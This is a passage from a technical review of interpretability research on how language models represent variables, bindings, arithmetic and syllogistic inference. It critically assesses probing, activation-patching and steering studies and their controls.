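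The texts share sentence structure as well as logic. GPT-5 had to keep the number and order of the steps, so a sentence that is conditional in one version is normally conditional in every other, with "if … then" in English and "wenn … dann" in German. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, step six refers to steps one and five by number in both topics and both languages. A model that represented only these sentence templates would show similar changes at matching steps, because every version would move from a conditional to a plain statement, or from a statement to a conclusion, at the same point.

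None of the controls in the paper excludes this explanation. Shuffling the steps breaks up the sequence of both templates and inferences, so the scores should collapse under either explanation. Using several languages removes most shared words but keeps the sentence types and the numbered references. A better control would keep every template and reference but change the terms so that the conclusions no longer followed. If the velocity and curvature scores stayed the same, they would not be measuring logic.

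Results from other models don't settle the matter either. Across six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, the logic scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.19 for velocity and from 0.46 to 0.58 for curvature, with no steady increase as the models grew. Zhou and colleagues take this stability as a sign of a general law. However, larger models usually reason better, so one would expect a measure of reasoning to rise with size. Even a small model can recognise a conditional sentence, so the scores may reflect that ability instead. Zhou and colleagues also don't relate the geometry to the accuracy of a model's answers, because they study only how models process a given text.

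The smooth flow is an assumption. Any finite set of distinct positions lies on some smooth curve, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously test smoothness on text, because text comes in separate tokens. They construct a continuous path by letting tokens enter the input gradually, but in normal use a model receives only whole tokens. The scores in the table do not depend on this assumption, because they use only the differences between successive positions.

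### Paths through the layers

Damirchi and colleagues study a different path, the one each token's representation takes from layer to layer. They measure the update that each layer adds to the residual stream, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. They first tested whether simple measures of this path, such as velocity (here the size of each update), curvature or total length, could distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Velocity worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own answers, and the results for Qwen2.5 14B were even less consistent.

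They then trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on all the updates for a question and a proposed answer. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the LSTM averaged 79.3% accuracy on eight other question sets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe. Its average accuracy was higher than the probe's for each of the eight training sets they tried, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

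The LSTM receives far more information than the probe, which uses one activation from one layer. When Damirchi and colleagues restricted the LSTM to a middle layer, its accuracy on the other question sets fell to 70.4%. When they gave a simpler network all the updates without their order, it reached 73.2%. These comparisons suggest that information from many layers and the order of the updates both improve accuracy.

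It is less clear that changes in activations are more informative than the activations themselves. Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtracting each layer's activations from the next layer's removes the content of the words and isolates the process of reasoning. But when trained on ARC-Challenge, an LSTM that read raw activations did better than one that read the changes, scoring 83.6%. When trained on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it did worse, at 69.9% against 76.8%. The changes at a token add up to the difference between its final and initial activations, so an LSTM that reads them could recover much of the content that the subtraction supposedly removes.

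The classifier also learned to recognise correct answers, which are not the same as valid inferences. One question set involves choosing the more fitting end to a story, and others test everyday knowledge. A classifier that detected whether an answer agreed with the model's knowledge could do well on all of them. Bi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that another method, GeoR, distinguishes correct reasoning from errors in eight reasoning models. Such detectors may help to monitor a model, but they do not identify the process that produced an answer. Damirchi and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

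### Inferring a hidden context

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang measured geometry in a task where a model's answers show whether it has generalised. On each trial, the model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is then given the correct answer. The task has two hidden contexts, and every correct answer in one is wrong in the other. The context switches without warning every 15 to 32 trials.

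The first answer after a switch is usually wrong. A model that learned four separate associations would then have to relearn each of them, while a model that inferred the context could reverse its answers to the other three words at once. Zeng and Wang therefore examined the first answer to a different word after the switch. If a model's answers at this point were right significantly more than half the time, they counted the session as showing inference.

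Each of 11 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, went through 30 sessions. Human participants showed inference in a larger share of sessions than the models did, and among the models the share rose with size.

For the geometry, Zeng and Wang recorded activations just before each answer. They trained a probe to distinguish the two contexts using two of the words and tested it on the other two. They also measured whether changing the context shifted the activation in the same direction for every word. With $h(s, k)$ for the average activation for word $s$ in context $k$, this shift is

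$$u_s = h(s, 2) - h(s, 1)$$

and their parallelism score is essentially the average cosine between the shifts for different words. In sessions that showed inference, the probe was 85% accurate on the held-out words and the parallelism score was 0.50. In the other sessions the figures were 75% and 0.41. Probes could identify the word itself with about 99% accuracy in both kinds of session. The advantage for context was greatest in the higher layers.

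This is better evidence for a variable than an ordinary probe provides, because the same direction distinguishes the contexts for words that the probe never saw in training. But the probe was also fairly accurate in sessions without inference, where a similar test just before a new word appeared gave about 90%. One reason may be that Zeng and Wang used correct trials from the whole session, most of them well after a switch, when the model had seen many examples of the current context. Model size may also contribute to the difference between sessions, because the main comparison pooled sessions from different models, and larger models showed inference more often and had more readable contexts.

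Zeng and Wang also fine-tuned models on sequences from the task and tested them with new invented words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Learning the task thus produced the geometry, though the geometry might have been a by-product of something else the models learned.

In the second, more informative training experiment, Zeng and Wang trained models only to make certain shifts parallel, including those between contexts, and not to predict the next token. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. Accuracy on the first answer to a different word rose by 21 percentage points when they applied this training to the higher layers, by 17 points for the middle layers, and by 5 points for the lower layers, though the last increase was not statistically significant.

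This suggests that the geometry contributes to inference, but the training also supplied information, because Zeng and Wang calculated the shifts by grouping activations by the true context, the correct response and the reward. The models may have improved because they learned to represent the hidden context more strongly, whether or not the shifts were parallel. One could test this by using the same labels to make the contexts easy to separate while allowing a different shift for each word.

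### The same parallelogram under both accounts

If the shifts were perfectly parallel and equally long, the activations for two words in two contexts would form a parallelogram, and three corners would determine the fourth:

$$h(\text{teq}, 2) = h(\text{teq}, 1) + \left[\,h(\text{baf}, 2) - h(\text{baf}, 1)\,\right]$$

A supporter of the geometric account can read this as a plain case of extrapolation, since the model applies to "teq" a shift it learned from "baf". On the symbolic account, the model has changed the value of a context variable and left the word unchanged, as a program would. Both descriptions fit the same sum, so measuring the angles more accurately would not help decide between them.

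Measurement can still narrow the possibilities. If the shift had a different direction for every word, later layers would have no common direction for reading the context, and the case for a variable would be much weaker, though a curved code might still exist. Parallel shifts show that the activations contain information in a form that a general rule could use. Testing whether later layers apply such a rule requires changing the context part of an activation, keeping the word part fixed, and observing how the output changes.

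## Intervening on activations: circuits for variables, arithmetic and two-step inference

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to search pretrained models for variables.

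### Changing a token's role without changing the token

Each of their prompts contains two complete examples of a pattern and a third that the model has to finish. Li and Webb later trained small networks on a very similar task. The tokens are random, so familiar associations between words are no help. Two of the prompts were:

| | First example | Second example | To finish | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
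| Prompt 1 (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

In both prompts, the first example ends with "iac" and the second ends with "ptest". Only the roles of these two tokens differ. In prompt 1, each repeats the first item of its example (role A), and in prompt 2, each repeats the middle item (role B).

Yang and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on prompt 2 and saved the activations at these two tokens. They then ran prompt 1 with the saved activations in place of its own at the same two positions. If the activations encode only the tokens, the output should not change, because the tokens are the same in both prompts. If they encode the roles, the model should now treat prompt 1 as an ABB pattern and finish "ks ixe" with "ixe". The patch cannot work by carrying over a finished answer, because "ixe" is not the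 right answer to either prompt.

Patching supports a stronger conclusion than probing because it shows whether changing the role changes the answer as a rule would require. But a patched run combines activations that never occur together in normal use, so the model might respond to them through a pathway it rarely uses. Researchers therefore also use ablation, removing a component's output and checking whether the model still does the task.

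The causal mediation score measures how far a patch shifts the model's preference. With $f$ for a token's output score in the normal run (before the softmax step) and $f^*$ for its score in the patched run, it is

$$s = \left[f^*(\text{ixe}) - f^*(\text{ks})\right] - \left[f(\text{ixe}) - f(\text{ks})\right]$$

Suppose "ks" scores 12 and "ixe" scores 8 in the normal run, and both score 10 in the patched run. Then $s = 0 - (-4) = 4$, even though the two answers are now tied. A positive score means that the difference between the answers' scores moved in the predicted direction, but not necessarily far enough to change the model's answer.

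### Three groups of attention heads

Llama 3.1 70B finished 95% of the patterns correctly. When Yang and colleagues patched its attention heads one at a time, relatively few had a significant effect, and these fell into three groups at successive depths.

In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within an example. In "iac ilege iac", they attend from the third token to the first, because the two match. In "ilege iac iac", they attend from the third token to the second. They then copy mainly information about the matching token's place in the example, rather than the token itself, as an ordinary copying head would. This in effect labels the third token "same as the first item" or "same as the second item". Attention allows this because, as Elhage and colleagues stressed, where a head attends is separable from what it copies.

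Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the third token of each complete example and copy its label. The last position then contains a prediction that the next item will have role A, but does not yet specify the token.

In later layers, retrieval heads use the predicted role to find the right token in the unfinished example and copy it. For "ks ixe" under ABA, they attend to "ks". Programmers call this indirection, in which a program stores a pointer to a place in memory and looks up whatever is there. To isolate these heads, Yang and colleagues used a different pair of prompts, which followed the same rule but had the last two tokens in reverse order, so that the answer changed while its role stayed the same.

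The largest single-head mediation scores were roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. When Yang and colleagues removed heads from any of the three groups, starting with the highest scores, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect. The model therefore needs all three groups for this task. Yang and colleagues also call the heads sufficient, but only in the sense that changing their outputs shifts the answer predictably. The experiment does not show that these heads could solve the task without the rest of the network.

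Symbolic induction heads differ from the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence of literal tokens. Across all heads, the scores for the two functions had a correlation of only 0.11. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with scores for producing function vectors, the activation patterns that make a model perform a task. Symbolic induction heads and function vector heads, which researchers discovered separately, may therefore be largely the same mechanism.

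Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 other models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and all had significant heads of each type in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Their architecture is probably not the reason, because Li and Webb's networks, most of which used the GPT-2 Small architecture, developed such heads when trained on the task itself.

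The same three stages appeared in analogies between letter strings, based on the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and in analogies between words, based on synonyms or antonyms. Both tasks were harder, and the heads involved were partly different. Head scores for the pattern task and the letter task had moderate to high correlations, but correlations involving word analogies were lower and sometimes negative, even between synonyms and antonyms. A single general-purpose mechanism for variables should rely on the same heads each time, so these results look more like several specialised circuits with a similar layout.

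### How far the variables are independent of the tokens

The label that a symbol abstraction head produces depends partly on the token. When Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts, the outputs were similar mainly when the roles matched, but also to some extent when the tokens matched. The same was true of symbolic induction heads.

The role could still be separable from the token within these outputs. To check, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens and tested it on entirely different tokens. It was more than 98% accurate, so some directions in the outputs represent the rule the same way for old and new tokens. But this probe doesn't show that later heads use only those directions. If they also use information about the token, the model's answers will depend slightly on content. Yang and colleagues suggest that this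 might explain content effects, but random tokens can't test the idea because they are neither plausible nor implausible.

The labels may also be less abstract than variables such as A and B. In a variant with four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB, symbolic induction heads found the relevant items mainly by their position within an example, which works when every example has the same layout. In a syllogism, the shared term can be the predicate of one premise and the subject of the other, and the premises can come in either order, so a label for a fixed position would not be enough to identify it.

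### Labels that link names to attributes

A model also has to keep track of which items belong together. Suppose a prompt states that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. When asked about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok". The weights may store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the activations can link Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label, which they call a binding ID. The activations for a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$ are then

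$$Z_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the items, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the labels. Unlike Smolensky's method, this needs no multiplication, because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token.

The formula suggests a way to swap labels without changing a word. Averaged over many prompts, the activation for the second country minus the activation for the first leaves roughly $b_A(2) - b_A(1)$, since the countries themselves cancel out. Adding this difference to the activation for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model, and measured how often it still gave the original pairing:

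| Labels swapped | Right about the first person | Right about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |
| Countries only, using random vectors of the same length | 98% | 100% |

Accuracy fell to almost zero after the swaps, so the model was consistently giving the other of the two possible answers. If the swaps had only damaged the activations, accuracy should have fallen to about half. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original answers, as it should if the model answers by matching labels.

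These labels are not just the locations of the words. Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position information so that the model processed the two people, or the two countries, as if they had swapped places in the text, and its answers hardly changed. The labels also don't depend much on the subject matter. In prompts with three pairs, they erased the labels and inserted ones from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 31% for random vectors, but labels from a task with short biographies gave only 47%.

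However, the labels do have a geometry. Weighted combinations of binding vectors also work as labels. But if two labels are too close together, the model mixes up the pairs and accuracy drops to about 50%, much as overlapping roles interfere in Smolensky's tables. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

Models use additional methods to retrieve items from longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks and found that retrieving an item by its position worked well near the beginning and end of a context but became unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word paired with it, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item. The label-swapping experiment could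 not have exposed the weakness of retrieval by position because it used only two pairs, so every pair was either first or last.

### Adding numbers on a helix and by two paths

Arithmetic is a useful comparison because the correct rule is known. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, find that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles round while moving along a line. A simple helix could represent the number $a$ as

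$$(a,\; \cos 36a^\circ,\; \sin 36a^\circ)$$

The first coordinate gives the size of the number, and the angle gives its last digit, since ten steps of 36° make a full circle.

Adding two such vectors adds the sizes correctly but not the last digits. For 7 and 5, the angles are 252° and 180°. The sum of their circular parts points halfway between them, to 216°, which represents 6. The right answer, 12, ends in 2, which is at 72°. To get there, the model has to rotate one vector by the other's angle, as in the small network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the proposed method the Clock algorithm because of this rotation.

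In their account, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, use it to produce the answer. The helix for $a + b$ has only nine parameters but fits activations at the last token well. At some layers, it fits them better than a 27-dimensional principal component analysis, which picks the directions with the most variation. Interventions also indicated that the helix affects the answer, and two other models had a similar one.

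Kantamneni and Tegmark regard computing the answer's helix as the central step in the Clock algorithm, and they take the presence of that helix as compelling evidence that all three models use the algorithm. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a feed-forward layer that had memorised a vector for every pair of digits could also produce points on a helix. Finding the answer on a helix therefore does not establish that the earlier layers performed a rotation.

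Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, appears to add numbers using a mixture of estimation and memory. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while the other uses the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5. Later layers combine the results to produce 95. This differs from the school method, which adds the units, carries a one and adds the tens.

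A rough estimate of a sum and its exact last digit can together give the exact answer. For 36 + 59, if the estimate is 92 and is off by at most four, the sum lies between 88 and 96, and only 95 in that range ends in 5. If the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105. A program that failed to carry would also give 85, but it would never give 105, so the pattern of errors could distinguish between the two methods.

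### Replacing an intermediate result

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The model may have inferred Texas first and then its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, they trained a replacement model, which approximates the original model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced how features influence one another on a single prompt. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

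This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, which they had identified from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

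The second step therefore accepts different states as input, much as a function in a program accepts different arguments. But for some places that are not US states, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. A rule for finding the capital of $x$ would not depend on how typical $x$ was. The interventions also set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their original values, so the result does not show how much the two-step path and the direct path each contribute in normal use.

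*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied straight-line extrapolation) extended this kind of intervention from single concepts to the relations among many. The researchers gave models descriptions and asked for the matching word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time. From its middle layers onward, its activations shared a subspace (a limited set of directions) in which the relations among concepts changed little from layer to layer.

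Xu and colleagues then corrupted parts of the prompt and restored only the part of the activation that lay in this subspace. At the best layers, this recovered about 91% of the lost performance when they had corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88% for the example words, and 98% for the final description. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less, but they are a weak control because the method of finding the subspace favours directions in which activations vary most, and a random subspace captures little of that variation. A better control would capture as much variation but lack the shared structure.

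Their transfer experiment is more informative. They measured the shift from one concept to another with one set of worked examples, rotated it to fit the subspace for a different set, and applied it there. They learned the rotation from some concepts and tested it on others. At the best layer, the shift changed the difference between the two words' log-probabilities by about 17, multiplying the odds in favour of the new word by more than 20 million. It was almost as effective as a shift measured with the same examples. This causal version of the parallelogram test shows that the model uses the relations among concepts when it produces an answer, but like the original test, it is consistent with both extrapolation and symbolic deduction.

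Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers reduced the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, which cuts its probability to about a third or less. Some performance remained, so the model had other ways to find the answer. The interventions had weaker effects in smaller models.

### Rules in vectors or collections of heuristics

Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models depends on symbolic mechanisms. They regard this as evidence against the view that models are stochastic parrots, and as partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that thought needs structured symbols. The interventions justify part of this conclusion, because they show that some operations inside these models act on roles. If a model only associated particular tokens with particular answers, we would not expect it to write "ixe" after a patch that changed only roles, or to swap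 Alice's and Bob's cities when researchers swapped their labels.

It is much less clear that the operations form general rules. A program can use one routine for every variable lookup, but language models seem to have several overlapping methods whose importance depends on the task and the position of the items. Word analogies and letter patterns rely on partly different attention heads. Direct binding replaces binding IDs in one task, positional retrieval becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin runs alongside the two-step one. Many of these components are heuristics, if "heuristic" means a method that works only under certain conditions.

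Whether a mechanism counts as a "rule" or a "heuristic" can also depend on how we describe it. Each of the two addition paths is a heuristic, but together they compute exact sums whenever the estimate is close enough. Most plausibly, models contain small operations on roles but lack a single mechanism that can apply any rule to any content. If so, they should handle new words in a familiar layout better than a familiar rule in a new layout.

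The evidence comes mostly from simple tasks in which researchers already knew what a good solution would look like. It may also overstate how orderly the models are. Yang and colleagues analysed attention patterns only on prompts that the model answered correctly. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which is what symbol abstraction and retrieval heads must select.

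A circuit found on one prompt may also be absent on another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme before the line began, but only in about half of the poems. The model may not have planned rhymes in the others, or the replacement model may have missed the relevant features.

None of these experiments tested an argument whose valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

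## Syllogisms: behaviour, representations and circuits compared

Syllogisms allow such a test because a researcher can keep an argument's form and change its words to make the conclusion true or false. Researchers have also searched for the directions in activation space and the attention heads that models use on syllogisms, so we can compare a model's answers with its internal processes.

### The 64 premise pairs

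Each statement in a syllogism has one of four forms: "all X are Y", "no X are Y", "some X are Y" or "some X are not Y". One premise relates a term A to the middle term B, the other relates B to C, and the conclusion relates A and C. Each premise can take any of the four forms and can mention its two terms in either order, which gives $(4 \times 2)^2 = 64$ premise pairs. If every term has at least one member, and the conclusion may mention A and C in either order, 27 of these pairs have a valid conclusion and the other 37 have none.

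Logicians often fix the order of the terms in the conclusion instead. Each premise pair then has four possible conclusions, which makes 256 complete forms, and 24 of these are valid.

### Content effects in people and models

Jonathan Evans and others found in 1983 that people often accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable. The most influential explanation, dual-process theory, holds that a fast, intuitive way of thinking competes with a slower, analytical one. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and others reported a similar bias in language models, both in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check an "if … then" rule. Their results showed this bias, known as the content effect, in models' answers but did not explain how it arises.

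Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi looked for an explanation in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 premise pairs and ten sets of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions were plausible and half were implausible. Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, had to reply only "valid" or "invalid". Qwen2.5 32B gave these results:

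| Kind of argument | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines | 100.00% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats | 60.92% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines | 67.50% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines | 98.04% |

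The model was more accurate when plausibility suggested the right answer. To measure the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues average this advantage over valid and invalid arguments:

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac12\left[(1.0000 - 0.6092) + (0.9804 - 0.6750)\right] = \tfrac12\,(0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348$$

The content effect would be 1 for a model that classified syllogisms only by plausibility and 0 for one that classified them only by form.

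The same four acceptance rates show that the model also responded to validity and was not simply checking whether the conclusion was true. It accepted 100% of the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 32.5% of the invalid ones. With implausible conclusions, it accepted 61% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones. On average, validity changed the acceptance rate by 63 percentage points and plausibility by 35.

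However, a system can separate most of these arguments without deducing anything. The invalid arguments all came from the 37 premise pairs from which nothing follows. Two old rules of thumb, that nothing follows from two negative premises or from two premises that begin with "some", identify 28 of those pairs. A system that rejected these 28 pairs and accepted everything else would classify 55 of the 64 pairs correctly, or 86%, without checking which term was which. Qwen2.5 32B was right 81.6% of the time. Its sensitivity to validity is therefore weak evidence that it traced the middle term from one premise to the other.

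When the models could write out their reasoning first, all ten became more accurate. Qwen2.5 32B reached 94.6%, and its content effect fell to 0.096. Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with written reasoning. Qwen3 32B was the only model that did not become less biased. It had the smallest content effect to begin with (0.063) and stayed at 0.064. Most of the accuracies with written reasoning were well above 86%, so the two rules of thumb cannot explain them.

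### Validity and plausibility as directions

To find out where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a direction for validity and another for plausibility. Each was a difference in means between activations recorded just before the model gave its verdict. For plausibility, the models judged single statements such as "all evergreens are pines" as true or false. The researchers grouped the activations by the model's verdicts rather than the correct answers because they wanted to know how the model represented its judgments.

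Adding or subtracting these vectors had almost no effect in early layers but reversed nearly every verdict in some late layers. At layers where both vectors were effective, the cosine similarity between them was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models studied most closely. The angle between them was therefore about 50 to 60 degrees, which is small for vectors with thousands of dimensions. For comparison, the validity vector's similarity to two control vectors, one distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones and the other broader terms from narrower ones, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

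Each vector could also change the other kind of judgment. Applying the plausibility vector while a model was judging validity reversed most verdicts in at least one layer of nine of the ten models, and the validity vector had a similar effect on judgments of truth. In the remaining model, Qwen3 4B, the vectors reversed about half. Something in the plausibility direction can therefore change a verdict on validity, but this doesn't establish that the model confuses the two concepts. "Valid" and "true" both express assent, while the labels in the control tasks do not, so the shared direction might represent assent in general. Anything that made a model more inclined to agree would then also push it towards "valid". A control task in which models accept or reject sentences for their grammar could help distinguish these explanations.

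Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested whether closer alignment goes with a larger content effect. Using 57 combinations of model and prompt, they fitted a regression that gives approximately

$$\text{CE} = -0.260 + 0.557 \times \text{similarity} + 0.188 \times \text{immediate answer}$$

where the last term is 1 if the model answers at once and 0 if it reasons in writing. The coefficient for similarity was statistically significant ($p = 0.017$), but its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.10 to 1.01. At a similarity of 0.6, the equation predicts a content effect of 0.26 for immediate answers and 0.07 with a chain of thought. Without written reasoning, the similarity would have to fall by about a third of a point to reduce the bias as much.

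Chain of thought reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity of the validity and plausibility vectors ($p = 0.625$), so alignment alone cannot explain the size of the content effect. The effect may also depend on how close each argument lies to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". In the paper's plots of the activations, many arguments lay close to this boundary when the model answered at once, and written reasoning moved them further away. Suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, so that a plausible conclusion which shifts an activation by 2 along the plausibility direction also shifts it by 1 along the validity direction. An argument at −0.5 on the validity scale would move to +0.5 and change from "invalid" to "valid", while an argument at −3 would move to −2 and stay invalid. The same alignment would therefore cause many errors when arguments lie near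 the boundary and few when they lie far from it.

Finally, the researchers tried to correct the bias. They took the average activation for validity questions, subtracted the average for plausibility questions, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations while the model judged validity. At the best layer, this reduced the content effect of Qwen2.5 32B from 0.348 to 0.072 and that of Qwen3 14B from 0.213 to 0.043. They compared all layers and selected one that reduced the bias without much loss of accuracy, so these are best cases. (The paper also reports that the accuracy of Qwen3 14B rose to 96.70%, but one of its tables gives the same number for chain of thought, so this may be a copying error.)

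Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. It made almost as many errors as before, but they no longer depended on plausibility. Removing the influence of content did not reveal a reliable rule, as we would expect if the model's immediate judgments of form were themselves largely heuristic.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the alignment comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. This explanation fits the extrapolation account well, but they did not test it.

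### A circuit that suppresses the middle term

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas studied how a much smaller model, GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights), completes syllogisms. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random capital letters as terms, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher score than B.

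Attention heads in fairly early layers first promote the wrong answer, B, by matching "A are" at the end of the prompt to "A are" in the first premise and copying what came next. Meanwhile, induction heads at the second B detect that B has appeared before. A head in layer 11 collects this information at the position of C and lowers the score of B. Finally, mover heads carry information from the terms to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B. Kim and colleagues summarise this as recitation of the first premise, suppression of the middle term, and transfer of the answer.

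They located the suppression by activation patching. They replaced the second B with a new letter, which broke the link between the premises, then restored activations from the intact prompt to find which ones brought back the preference for C. To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the outputs of attention heads with average values. Performance fell when they replaced the heads in the circuit, so the circuit is necessary. The model kept its full performance when they replaced all the other heads instead, so the circuit is also sufficient for arguments about letters. The results held when they replaced letters with numbers or "all … are" with "each … is".

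The result was weaker when the arguments used real words. For arguments such as "all men are humans; all humans are mortal", the circuit was still necessary, and keeping only the circuit intact restored most of the performance. For arguments with false premises, such as "all pilots are people; all people are blond", the circuit was necessary but no longer sufficient. The model therefore also relied on other heads, which Kim and colleagues suspect encode knowledge of the world.

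They found further evidence by changing only the subject of the argument. Whether the subject is "men" or "pilots" should not affect the choice between the middle term and the right answer. On average, the change had no effect on the difference between the two scores when the terms were letters, but reduced it by 0.66 when they were words. The effect with words varied greatly between arguments (standard deviation 1.27). The content effect thus appears inside the model as well as in its answers.

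The circuit treats the repeated term the same way whichever letter it is, so it meets part of the definition of a symbolic mechanism. But suppressing a repeated term is not deduction, because the same process could also complete an invalid argument. Given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", a process that suppressed B and moved C to the end would answer C, although this conclusion does not follow. All cats and all dogs are animals, but no cats are dogs. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, and their prompts already supplied the conclusion's quantifier and subject, so their experiments do not show whether the circuit can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. They describe the circuit as a mechanism for correcting errors and say that human experts reason differently, by applying abstract rules.

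The circuit is not a general method for naming the remaining term. Across the 15 forms that are valid without any assumption about existence, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60%. The model scored 24% or less on all four forms in which the middle term is the predicate of both premises, although a rule for handling middle terms should work regardless of their position. This fits the expectation that models handle new words in a familiar layout better than a familiar task in a new layout.

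Among the other models, Llama 3.2 1B had a compatible circuit, while two small Qwen2.5 models suppressed the middle term at the end of the prompt instead of at C. Qwen2.5 1.5B correctly completed all the syllogisms about letters, 99% of those that agreed with common beliefs, and 90% of those that conflicted with them. In larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed, and in more complicated ways. The vectors found in a 32-billion-parameter model and the heads found in GPT-2 Medium may not belong to the same mechanism, particularly since the larger model judged complete arguments and GPT-2 Medium only had to supply a missing word.

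### Do all unicorns exist?

Logicians disagree about whether some syllogisms are valid. "All unicorns are horses; all horses are mammals; so some unicorns are mammals" is valid in traditional logic, where "all unicorns are horses" implies that there are unicorns. In modern logic, that premise means "if anything is a unicorn, it is a horse", which is true even if unicorns do not exist, so the conclusion does not follow. The question of whether a statement implies that its subject exists is called existential import. Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid in traditional logic, and only 15 of those are valid in modern logic.

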